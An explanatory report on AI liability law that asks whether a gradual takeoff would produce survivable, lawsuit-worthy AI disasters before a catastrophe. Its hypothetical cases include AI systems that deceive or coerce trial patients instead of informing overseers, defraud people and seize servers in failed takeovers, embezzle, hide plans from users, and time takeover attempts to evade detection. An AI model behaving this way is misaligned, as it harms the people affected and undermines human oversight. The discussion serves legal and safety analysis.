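# Slow AI takeoff and intermediate AI disasters as a basis for legal liability

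## The argument and the ideas it uses

Liability for intermediate AI disasters is a proposed way to make the companies that build advanced AI more careful. An intermediate disaster is serious harm from AI that society survives and can respond to. When one occurs, a court would make the developer pay for the damage. In more ambitious versions of the proposal, the developer would also pay for part of a much larger catastrophe that the same conduct risked but did not cause. The idea belongs to tort law, the branch of civil law under which people sue whoever harmed them. It depends on the forecast that AI will improve gradually enough for survivable disasters to come before an unsurvivable one.

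The proposal responds to a gap in ordinary liability, which cannot make a developer pay for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, as the law professor Gabriel Weil observes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but liability also falls short in much smaller disasters. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said current insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. US regulatory agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so that would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm grows further.

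Harm is compensable if it is small and traceable enough for a court to award damages that the victims can collect. It is non-compensable if it is too large for that or leaves no court to award damages. The worst non-compensable harm is a decisive failure, a catastrophe after which people cannot recover control or no working court remains. A million deaths in a country whose courts still function would be non-compensable but not decisive.

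### Two meanings of "slow"

Takeoff is AI's transition from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, in definitions collected by the research group AI Impacts: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of the later debate measures takeoff by economic growth instead. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, and called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Christiano also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

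World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate for general readers. That is growth of about 2.8% a year, compared with about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. In a growing economy, any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles, so the test for slow takeoff is meaningful only if the four years must end before the one year begins.

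A takeoff can count as slow by this test and still be fast. Output might double over four years and then double again in the fifth, which most people would hesitate to call slow. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same complaint about the terminology. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano explains that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems start transforming the economy before the strongest ones arrive.

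"Slow" conflates two properties that matter to a court in different ways. One is continuity, which means that each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, so there are systems between the harmless and the overwhelming. The other is calendar time, the months or years that development takes. Either can occur without the other. If AI systems did most of the work of AI research, a long series of small improvements might fit into a few months. Or a developer might spend five years on a single project and produce a system far more capable than any before it, with no intermediate system to cause a smaller accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, gave an example of continuity over a short time in the exchange with Christiano. One hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, there was a reactor that had almost reached one.

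A lawsuit needs both continuity and enough calendar time. If takeoff isn't continuous, there may be no smaller accident to sue over. Even if there is one, the court may not have time to reach a judgment before the next, more dangerous system is running.

Christiano's test measures neither of them directly, since it tracks the economic effect of AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how AI could improve steadily but make up so little of the economy that it barely affects output until it is about to transform everything. Such a takeoff would be continuous in capability but still fail the output test. The relevant question for liability is what the systems can do and whom they can hurt, whether or not economic growth has changed. This report therefore uses "gradual takeoff" to mean a continuous one, which may take only a few years.

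### Liability as a price on risk

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a car crash, a punch, a defective product or a botched operation. The economic case for tort law starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If a developer sells an AI system to a customer and the system injures a bystander, neither party to the sale bears the loss and the price does not include it. Developers will then build too many dangerous systems and spend too little on safety, unless liability makes them pay for the harm.

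A tax could in principle do the same. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains the preference for lawsuits by comparing AI with climate change. A tax suits carbon dioxide because governments can measure each ton, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. With AI, it is hard to measure how much a single training decision adds to overall risk, but an actual injury will more often be traceable to one system and the company behind it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give tort a smaller role, treating it as one mechanism among others and subsidiary to regulation.

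Courts use two main rules to decide who pays for harm. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if the victim proves that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

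The economist Steven Shavell's survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), sets out what each rule does to incentives. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society does best when the company picks the *x* that minimises total cost:

*x + p(x)h*

Call that level *x\**. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* after every accident, so its own expected cost is the same expression and it chooses *x\**. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at *x\**. The company then also takes the right amount of care, because falling short would make it liable for all of *h*, while meeting the standard means it pays nothing for accidents that still happen.

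Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of the activity goes on. Under negligence, a careful company bears only the cost of its precautions, *x\**, while victims bear the remaining expected harm, *p(x\*)h*. Its product is too cheap by that amount, so the company sells too much. The excess grows with the harm that care cannot prevent, so the problem is serious if AI remains dangerous after a developer has taken every known precaution. Courts do not usually correct for it. In Weil's example, a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV. The court will ask about speeding, texting and drinking, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed so large a car. By the same logic, a court would examine how a developer tested its system, but not the decision to build it.

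Negligence also requires more knowledge, because a judge or jury must work out what proper care would have been. Under strict liability, they need to establish only the harm and its cause. Both rules require proof of causation, traditionally that the defendant more probably than not caused the loss.

The usual remedy is compensatory damages, money meant to cover the victim's actual loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. US courts generally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but economists also see them as a way to make up for cases in which injurers don't pay. If injurers avoid paying in three cases out of four, a court can make them pay for the full expected harm by charging four times the harm in the fourth. Weil's proposal extends this reasoning to catastrophes, for which injurers never pay. Courts would collect damages for them in advance, in "near miss"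 cases, where someone has suffered a compensable harm and the same failure could plausibly have gone far worse.

Liability deters developers by making them expect to pay for harm. Courts award damages after the harm has happened, so an award protects the public only if developers foresaw it when they decided what to build and release.

### The judgment-proof developer

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. In the notation above, a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead of *x + p(x)h*, so it ignores any harm beyond *y*.

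As a result, the company takes too little care and enters dangerous businesses it should stay out of. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the most it can lose is the $100 million.

A hypothetical example shows how far the expected harm from an AI system could exceed what its developer expects to pay. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, including insurance, and its next system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 million. If a delay costing $100 million would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. Under strict liability, though, it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $5 million, so a developer that considers only its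 own finances would go ahead on schedule.

A negligence rule narrows the gap a little. Shavell shows that taking care removes liability altogether under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. If a court would count the delay as reasonable care, waiting saves the developer its entire $10 million expected payment, which is twice as much as under strict liability but still far less than the $100 million that waiting costs. The larger saving could be enough to make a company wait if it had more assets relative to the harm. Shavell proves that under negligence an injurer can take fully efficient care even when its assets are somewhat less than the harm it might cause.

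Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that the premium reflects the whole expected loss. This works well when insurers can see how careful their customers are. When they cannot, a fully insured company has less reason to take care than one with its own assets at stake. Governments can also require a minimum of assets, though Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may exclude some parties who ought to be allowed to take part. Shavell's other remedies include liability for parent companies, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties.

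No remedy that relies on payment after the event could fully compensate for the largest AI disasters, because no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss and no company has that much money. This explains the interest in making developers pay earlier, for smaller accidents, while they are solvent and the courts still function.

### The five premises

The full argument has five premises.

1. Takeoff is continuous. Between today's AI and systems that could overpower humanity there will be systems of intermediate ability, each only somewhat more capable than the last.

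2. A continuous takeoff brings compensable harm before decisive failure. Some intermediate systems will injure people or destroy property, on a scale that courts can handle and in a way that victims can trace to a developer.

3. Courts or legislatures can act on that harm in time. Developers must come to expect liability while they can still change the systems that matter, so this premise depends on calendar time where the first depends on continuity.

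4. The resulting awards can be large enough to reflect the unrealised catastrophe. Someone must estimate how likely the worse outcome was and how bad it would have been, the law must permit an award on that basis, and the developer must be able to pay it.

5. What developers do to avoid the small harms also lowers the large risk. A company that fears lawsuits over minor accidents must respond with measures that make a decisive failure less likely too.

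Weil proposes near-miss damages, as does the economist Robin Hanson in *Foom Liability*. These need all five, although Hanson would expect near misses even in a fast takeoff. *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* suggests test-case litigation, in which an organisation finds people with claims against AI companies and supplies their lawyers. Such litigation doesn't need the fourth when it seeks payment only for harm that has already happened, but it then depends even more on the fifth. Compulsory insurance eases the third, because developers pay premiums before anyone is hurt, but it still needs the second and fourth, because insurers will charge only for awards they expect to pay.

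## What counts as an intermediate disaster

The liability argument depends on intermediate disasters, which are serious but survivable harms. Their upper limit is the point where decisive failure begins. Their lower limit is vaguer, because no agreed number of deaths or dollars lost separates a disaster from ordinary AI harm, such as a false statement that damages someone's reputation or bad advice that costs a customer money.

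In the liability debate, a near miss is an accident that caused some harm but could have been far worse, whereas in everyday speech it is an accident that didn't happen. Filan offered Weil an example from outside AI, in which an air force accidentally drops a nuclear bomb on a farmer's field. Five of the bomb's six safeguards fail, but the sixth prevents an explosion, and only some crops are damaged. Filan imagined the farmer suing for both the crops and the explosion that nearly happened. Without the crop damage, the farmer would have no case. This damage is too minor to call a disaster, but Weil's proposal doesn't strictly require one, since any injury that a court can compensate would be enough.

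A warning shot is an event that leads people to take a larger AI danger seriously, whether or not it injures anyone. Filan and Weil use the term for accidents that would lead to lawsuits, but the two categories only partly overlap. If a developer finds in a laboratory test that its model lies to testers, the result may alarm researchers and governments, but nobody can sue because nobody has been hurt. A chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime gives that person a reason to sue, though the error is poor evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

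Some intermediate disasters are not near misses. If a braking fault in a fleet of driverless cars killed 50 people, the harm would be serious, but the fault could not have led to anything much worse than more crashes. And a near miss does not serve as a warning if investigators blame it on something other than the AI.

### The dispute over "warning shot"

Writers on AI risk disagree about how many minds an event must change to count as a warning shot. Under one demanding definition, it must change the minds of more than half of the officials, AI researchers and others who currently doubt or dismiss existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The accompanying example is an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea before anyone stops it.

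Critics reply that this bar is too high. COVID-19 probably doesn't meet it as a warning about civilisation-ending pandemics, and by the same standard there may never be another warning shot for any existential risk. A lower bar would include events that alarm many people but don't convince most doubters, such as AI systems embezzling from their employers or AI soldiers deserting. Someone who expects no warning shots and someone who expects many may be predicting the same accidents and only defining the term differently.

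Another complaint is that the term is circular. If a warning shot is whatever convinces people of a danger, then promising to act after one means only promising to act once people are convinced, without specifying in advance which events would count. Observers can disagree about whether a chatbot threatening a user is an early sign of something worse or a bug that the developer can patch within the week. Even a persuasive book might meet the definition, although it isn't an accident.

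"Warning shot" would therefore make a poor legal test, because a court can't determine what a developer owes from how many people an accident frightened. It is also hard to establish whether a failure could have been much worse, and experts will disagree. But that question is about what the system could do, so lawyers can present evidence on it even if the public never noticed the accident.

### What near-miss liability requires

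Any lawsuit worth bringing needs an identifiable victim, harm the victim can trace to the defendant, and damages the victim can collect. Near-miss liability also needs a failure that could have caused much more harm.

An intermediate disaster needs a victim because carelessness is not a tort until it hurts someone. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) lists the four elements of negligence as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. A pedestrian can't sue every speeding driver who might have hit them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the case of Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. Buckley had no symptoms, and the court rejected his claims for the fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. On this reasoning, if a developer carelessly releases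 a dangerous AI system but it doesn't hurt anyone, nobody has a negligence claim, however large the risk was.

Adar and Perry want to abolish the harm requirement. People exposed to an unreasonable risk could then ask a court to stop it, or claim damages based on the risk itself. For AI, that would remove much of the need to wait for an intermediate disaster. It would probably not help with the laboratory test, which puts nobody outside the laboratory at risk. The test result could still matter in a later case. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company's own safety research can become evidence that it knew of a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages.

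The victim's loss must also be of a kind that the law compensates. Negligence law mainly covers bodily injury and property damage. It imposes no general duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss, so someone who loses their savings to fraud by an AI system is easy to identify as a victim but may have no negligence claim against the system's developer.

To trace the cause, victims must identify the system that harmed them and connect the injury to something the developer did. Ramakrishnan notes that this is easier when a criminal used a model through the developer's own servers, which can keep logs. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the criminal can run a private copy and leave no such logs.

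The harm must also have been foreseeable. Weil gave Filan the example of a driver who cuts someone off in traffic and delays them by 30 seconds. Two miles later, another car hits the delayed driver. The collision would not have happened without the delay, but courts would not hold the first driver liable, because nobody could have foreseen it. With AI, foreseeability depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. Developers can foresee that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might hurt somebody, but they can rarely foresee exactly how.

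Whether damages can be collected depends partly on the insurance market. Weil would start with a low limit, such as the $10 billion available under current policies, and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage. At $10 million a life, a $100 billion policy would cover 10,000 deaths. Weil's original paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion, or 100,000 deaths.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) proposes testing the last condition by checking whether the precautions that would have made the victim's injury less likely would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate. Because this is a matter of degree, Weil expresses it as an elasticity. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the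 elasticity is 0.2, and the victim has a weaker claim to punitive damages.

This test excludes the defamatory chatbot even if the same model could help someone build a biological weapon, because making the model more accurate about people's criminal records would not reduce that danger.

Weil wants courts to estimate the risk as it stood when the developer trained or released the system, using what the developer knew or should have known. Hindsight distorts the estimate in both directions. Once a system has failed, its developer will probably withdraw it, so the chance that it will cause a catastrophe is close to zero. But the failure also makes it seem more likely that the system was already badly misaligned, which the developer may have had no way of knowing.

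### Four hard cases

The conditions give different results in four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Victim with a claim | Traceable cause | Collectable damages | Could have gone much further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run clinical trial that deceives patients | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably, unless the system's goals were narrow |
| Failed takeover that defrauds people | Victims, but perhaps no claim against the developer | Probably | Yes for the fraud, doubtful for the wider risk | Yes |
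| AI-assisted terrorist attack that kills a million | Yes | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Trading system that breaks into hospital records | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Depends on which precaution was missing |

In Weil's own example, the clinical trial, a company puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. Some of them fall ill and sue. Weil suggested to Filan that there might be a few hundred victims. Their injuries are physical, and the trial's records should help establish how they came to enrol. Even if 300 of them died, the loss would be about $3 billion at the regulators' figure, well within the limits of insurance.

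The two sides would argue mainly about how much worse the harm could have been. Weil reasons that the company must have believed the system was aligned, or it would not have released it. Since the company was wrong, it couldn't have been confident that the system would fail only in this limited way. The company's best defence would be that the system was myopic. If the system's only goal was to finish the trial, whether or not it was caught afterwards, it would have had no reason to seek power. Weil accepts that a developer with strong evidence of this before release may not have risked anything much worse, but doubts that many developers could produce such evidence.

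The example is easier than a real case because Weil stipulates why the system misbehaved. In court, the company could say that someone had carelessly instructed the system to fill the places by any means. The same injuries would then be weaker evidence of a danger beyond the trial.

Weil's other example is a failed takeover. An AI system scams people on the internet to build up resources, perhaps seizes control of the server it runs on, and does some harm before its operators shut it down. This is closely related to a decisive failure because the system was attempting one, yet the fraud victims have lost only money. Ramakrishnan compares them to someone who loses money by trusting the market predictions of a stock trader's escaped parrot. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the parrot escaped through the trader's carelessness, and existing negligence law treats the two cases alike.

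Ramakrishnan thinks this result is wrong and wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be fraud if a human did it. California law gives some support for treating such conduct as a sign of greater danger. Its definition of the "catastrophic risk" that large AI developers must plan for includes a model doing, without meaningful human oversight, what would be theft by false pretences if a human did it. But the law requires developers to publish their plans for managing such risks, not to compensate victims.

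Unless courts accept a duty of this kind, victims of the clearest near misses could be unable to sue the developer for negligence. This problem would not arise if even one person suffered a physical injury or property damage. Liability also works poorly when a takeover attempt comes too close to success. Weil concedes that if an attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding, damages that reflected the risk would be too large to collect.

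In the terrorist attack, the dead and their families are easy to identify. The families would have to show that the attacker could not have done it without the model's help, though Ramakrishnan finds that courts often require less proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. Even if the families won, there would not be enough money. A $10 billion insurance policy divided among a million deaths pays $10,000 for each. The attack is an intermediate disaster if the country's institutions survive it, but it is not a useful basis for near-miss liability, because it is the sort of loss for which developers should already have paid, for instance after an earlier attacker had used the same model to kill 20 people. That smaller attack could meet all four conditions. Weil's scheme covers criminal misuse of AI as well as misalignment.

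The trading case involves both a careless user and a dangerous system. Suppose an investment firm gives an AI system unrestricted internet access and tells it to maximise profit in any way it can. The system bets that a hospital company's shares will fall, then breaks into the company's computers and publishes patients' records to drive the price down. One patient loses her job because of what her records reveal.

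She can identify the firm and probably the developer, and either could afford to compensate her. Her claim against the developer is less certain because, as Ramakrishnan notes, the tort of publicly disclosing private facts currently requires recklessness rather than ordinary carelessness. The hospital company could also have difficulty recovering its losses. If the intruder only reads a database and destroys nothing, tort law may not cover the cost of investigating the break-in and improving security.

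Whether the break-in was a near miss depends on what should have prevented it. The firm could have restricted the system's internet access and told it to trade lawfully. Those measures would have protected the patients, but the underlying model would be just as likely to commit crimes for its next user. If the developer could have trained the model to refuse to break the law for profit, that training might also have made far worse crimes less likely. The patient's lawyers could seek damages beyond her own loss only if they showed that such training was available.

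## Why a gradual takeoff should bring harm before decisive failure

Victims can bring cases like these only if the failures behind them happen while courts still work. A continuous takeoff ensures that AI systems of intermediate ability will exist, but those systems might injure nobody, or the first one to cause serious harm might also be the one that nobody can stop. Writers on AI risk have given four main reasons to expect survivable harm first. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so one could be wrong even if the others hold.

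### Weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build it first. He concludes that people will build a very powerful AI before an incredibly powerful one and, by the same reasoning, a slightly less powerful AI before the very powerful one.

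The argument assumes that weaker AI is easier to build than stronger AI, that developers compete to build it, and that it is nearly as useful. If so, weaker systems will be in wide use before overwhelming ones exist. For the weaker systems to hurt anyone, companies must also use them while they still have dangerous flaws.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, the AI safety researcher said that in a gradual takeoff, AI systems are likely to fail in ways that fall short of extinction before they fail in ways that cause it. Developers would presumably learn from the earlier failures. Shah gave fairness as a precedent: researchers noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly, and a great deal of research on the problem followed, while companies kept using the systems. Shah thought the companies were right to do so because the benefits outweighed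 the unfairness. A flawed product that is too useful to withdraw, and that keeps affecting people while its makers try to fix it, would also lead to lawsuits.

Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that a slightly worse version of something is nearly as useful. In his exchange with Christiano, he asks for an example of a company that came before Amazon, shared 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and grew to a tenth of Amazon's market value. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, yet they have nothing close to 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

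Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change could make a huge difference when it finally came. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would find such a change soon. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When the company finally opens one, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the chief executive had neglected something obvious for years. Yudkowsky answers that the chimpanzee case proves that a small change can unlock a very wide range of abilities. AI researchers might find that change before weaker systems have spread through the economy, particularly if regulators keep those systems off the market. Yudkowsky has said, without joking, that AI might destroy the world before the average person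 can buy a self-driving car.

The history of technology gives each view some support. A team led by Katja Grace searched 38 historical trends for sudden jumps and found ten that were large and robust. The team had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so this count probably overstates how common they are. Some jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. For example, the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped with the first nonstop flight, which was far faster than any ship, because earlier aeroplanes could not make that crossing at all.

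Most of this dispute is about economic impact, but liability requires much less. A weak system can injure someone without transforming the economy. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slower versions of the aircraft that finally worked. But early aircraft could kill people even when they were almost useless for transport. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider crash in 1896, seven years before the Wrights' first powered flight.

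Christiano has never been certain of a slow takeoff. A comment evidently by him, in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Takeoff counts as fast here if economic output doubles within one year before it has completed a doubling over four years. Most of that probability is for takeoffs that only just count as fast, and the comment puts extreme jumps, in which AI goes almost directly from modest to overwhelming ability, below 10%. The probability of an extreme jump matters more for liability, because a takeoff that only just counts as fast would still include intermediate systems that could hurt people.

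### More ways to fall short than to succeed

Hanson's *Foom Liability* starts with the extreme scenario and considers how much it requires. An AI assigned to improve itself must find an unusually large innovation that nobody else knows about. The innovation must help with a very wide range of tasks and keep producing rapid gains as the system becomes many times more capable. The AI must also become an agent with wide-ranging goals, and its values must change radically as it grows. Its owners must fail to notice, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or resist being stopped.

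The description of an existential AI disaster is so specific that Hanson expects many more scenarios to resemble it without ending the same way. The AI might try and fail to hide its plans or seize control, or it might succeed at both but lack the breadth of ability to do existential damage.

Hanson doesn't put numbers on this, but a simple calculation shows what the claim depends on. Hanson's proposed damages formula counts eight aggravating conditions, so suppose that a catastrophe needs eight things to go wrong, and that each has the same independent probability *p*. All eight go wrong with probability *p⁸*. Exactly seven go wrong with probability *8p⁷(1 − p)*, because any one of the eight could be the exception. The number of near misses for every catastrophe is therefore:

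*8(1 − p)/p*

If each condition has a 50% chance, there are eight near misses for every catastrophe. If each has a 90% chance, there are 0.9. The two are equally common when each condition has about an 89% chance. Someone who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly be agentic, deceptive and hard to control therefore has little reason to share Hanson's expectation.

Whether the conditions are independent matters as much as the value of *p*. An AI capable enough to deceive its owners may also be capable enough to resist their attempts to shut it down. If the conditions tend to occur together, most systems will meet either very few of them or all of them, and fewer will fall in between.

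Not every near miss produces a victim. If the owners are careful enough to notice the problem and switch the system off, nobody outside the company has anything to sue over. Liability requires near misses in which disaster is averted only after the AI has started to do damage.

Even if near misses are more common than catastrophes, a catastrophe may happen first. If there are eight near misses for every catastrophe, the chance that the first event is a catastrophe is one in nine. This is less of a problem for Hanson's proposal than for a plan that relies on an accident to change public opinion. If the liability rule is already in force, developers may take care before anything has happened, because they only have to think a near miss is likely enough to be worth avoiding.

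### Some deceivers get caught

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI systems to be closely related and doubts that deceptive ones would give early warning. A critic of his *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* noted that people often deceive one another and many get caught, and argued that deceptive AI systems would also reveal themselves.

The critic had in mind something more ordinary than an AI that tries to take over the world and fails. An example would be a system that deceives a chief executive into giving it all the company's money, then uses the money for some other purpose. The deception succeeds, but someone is bound to ask where the money went.

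Another participant in the debate objected that an AI with long-term plans would do better to wait than to commit such a theft, because the chief executive would try to recover the money and would at least shut the system down. Exceptions included a system that used the money to copy itself to North Korea, or one with a short-term goal that it could achieve before anyone noticed. The critic replied that, by the same reasoning, no human would deceive another until they were able to take over the world. Many human fraudsters go ahead even though they also face punishment.

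The comparison holds only if AI systems vary as people do, so that some are clumsy or impatient, or want something small enough to take now. The other participant accepted that early deception was likely in a slow takeoff with many different AI systems, but did not expect takeoff to go that way. If most systems are near-copies of one another, there may be no incompetent fraudsters among them.

People must also recognise deception when they find it. Shah told AI Impacts that if AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had seen similar but less harmful deception earlier. The interviewers asked whether people might mistake the early cases for ordinary malfunctions. Shah expected an investigation whenever an AI was found to have withheld information, but admitted having no particular argument that people would always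 be able to tell the difference.

Hubinger's critic later gave rough probabilities for several levels of harm, assuming that takeoff is continuous and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of each kind of harm are doing a significant share of the world's work.

| Type of event | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot hides dust under the rug, knowing its owner would object | 95% |
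| Conduct comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and humans stop it | 20% |

These are one critic's guesses, and the critic described the last as little more than a refusal to rule the event out. They still show that the chance of liability differs from the chance of harm. Embezzlement is one of the more likely events, but its victims lose only money and may have no negligence claim against the developer. The owner of a destroyed building would have a much better claim, but the critic thought an event on that scale only somewhat more likely than not.

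### Attacks that come too early

An AI system planning a takeover could misjudge when to act. Waiting would be risky because its developer might discover the plan or replace the system with a newer one. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes a model that expects its values to change before it is strong enough to take over, so it might make a clumsy attempt early, such as seizing a laboratory and giving itself more computing power. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system that excels in some areas might overestimate its competence in others that a takeover requires.

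The blogger titotal tested the idea with simple simulations in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), named after a video-game player who charges into battle before the rest of the team is ready. In the basic version, 1,000 hostile AI systems are secretly preparing to attack humanity. Each needs ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. None knows how long it needs, so each makes its own estimate and attacks when that time is up. The estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two.

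The systems are right on average, but the first attack comes from the most overconfident one. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is usually more than three standard deviations below the mean, so the first attack comes more than six years too early. titotal then varied the number of systems and the rate at which they improve.

| Set-up | First attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 systems, ten years needed | Most often after about 3.8 years |
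| 10 systems, ten years needed | Most often after about 7.5 years, and almost never well prepared |
| 3 systems, ten years needed | Sometimes well prepared |
| Releases spread over five years; preparation needed falls from ten years to one | Median of 1.7 years, and 7.6 years too early |
| Releases spread over 50 years; preparation needed falls from 100 years to one | Well prepared |
| The same, but falling from 70 years to one | Too early |

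In the first three rows, the first attack is well prepared only if every system estimates ten years or more. Each system has a 50% chance of doing so, which makes the probability of a well-prepared first attack one in eight with three systems, about one in 1,000 with ten, and effectively zero with 1,000.

In the 50-year version, early systems misjudge the preparation they need by about ten years in either direction, and later systems by as little as a tenth of a year. An early system that needs 100 years but underestimates this by 30 still plans to wait 70. By then, a later system that needs only one year, and knows it, has already attacked. Early failures are therefore least likely when the first systems recognize that they are far from ready and their successors improve quickly. If the early systems need only 70 years, some are overconfident enough to attack first.

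titotal calls the simulations illustrative and warns against treating them as predictions. The results depend heavily on the assumption that each system makes its own independent error. If 1,000 copies of one model all made the same estimate, they would behave like a single system, and the first attack would be well prepared half the time. The systems also ignore their own fallibility. One that waited until it was 99.999% sure of winning could misjudge by years and still succeed. titotal accepts this but doubts that every system would be so cautious. A sufficiently rapid takeoff would also break the model, unless weaker systems attacked before it began.

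The simulations also do not estimate how much harm a failed attack would do, or whether it would hurt anyone outside the company that built the system.

Besides hostile AI, titotal considers early harm from criminals who use AI and from well-meaning AI that makes mistakes. Few people would want to rule the world, but many more would like to rob Fort Knox or seize control of a billion-dollar company. Those goals are also easier to achieve, so criminals should be able to use AI for them sooner. In one of titotal's examples of a mistake, a logistics system misreads the label on a package of smallpox and sends it to a food science laboratory, where it starts a pandemic. Such crimes and accidents would add to the number of potential lawsuits, though not all would be near misses for a takeover.

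Some people who expect a fast takeoff agree that an early disaster would come from a weak system. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent opponent would give no warning, so a disaster that did serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much less intelligent AI. It cautions that people would then learn the wrong lesson. After a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. A court could award damages to the victims whatever the public concluded, but it would need to understand the failure correctly to decide what larger risk the developer had taken.

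### A model with four generations

A hypothetical model shows how these arguments depend on intermediate systems. In the model, AI develops in four generations. Each of the first three has a 10% chance of a visible but survivable failure. The fourth has a 2% chance, because a system that powerful is more likely either to behave well or to cause a decisive failure. The chance of decisive failure rises over the four generations from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and then 20%. A generation can have one kind of failure or neither, and each run of the model ends at the first failure.

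In 100 − 10 − 0.01 = 89.99% of runs, neither failure occurs in the first generation. In the second generation, visible failure comes first in 10% of those runs, or 9.00% of the total, and decisive failure in 0.1% of them, or 0.09% of the total. The same steps give the remaining rows.

| Generation | Runs that reach it | Visible failure comes first | Decisive failure comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
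| 1 | 100% | 10.00% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 89.99% | 9.00% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 80.90% | 8.09% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 72.00% | 1.44% | 14.40% |
| Total | | 28.53% | 15.31% |

Visible harm comes first in about 29% of runs and decisive failure in about 15%. In the other 56%, neither happens.

If AI instead jumps directly from the first generation to the fourth, visible failure comes first in 10% of runs in the first generation and in 2% of the 89.99% of runs that reach the fourth, or about 12% of all runs. Decisive failure comes first in 0.01% of runs in the first generation and in 20% of those that reach the fourth, or about 18% of all runs. Neither happens in the remaining 70%. The first and last systems are as dangerous as before, but decisive failure is now more likely than visible harm to come first.

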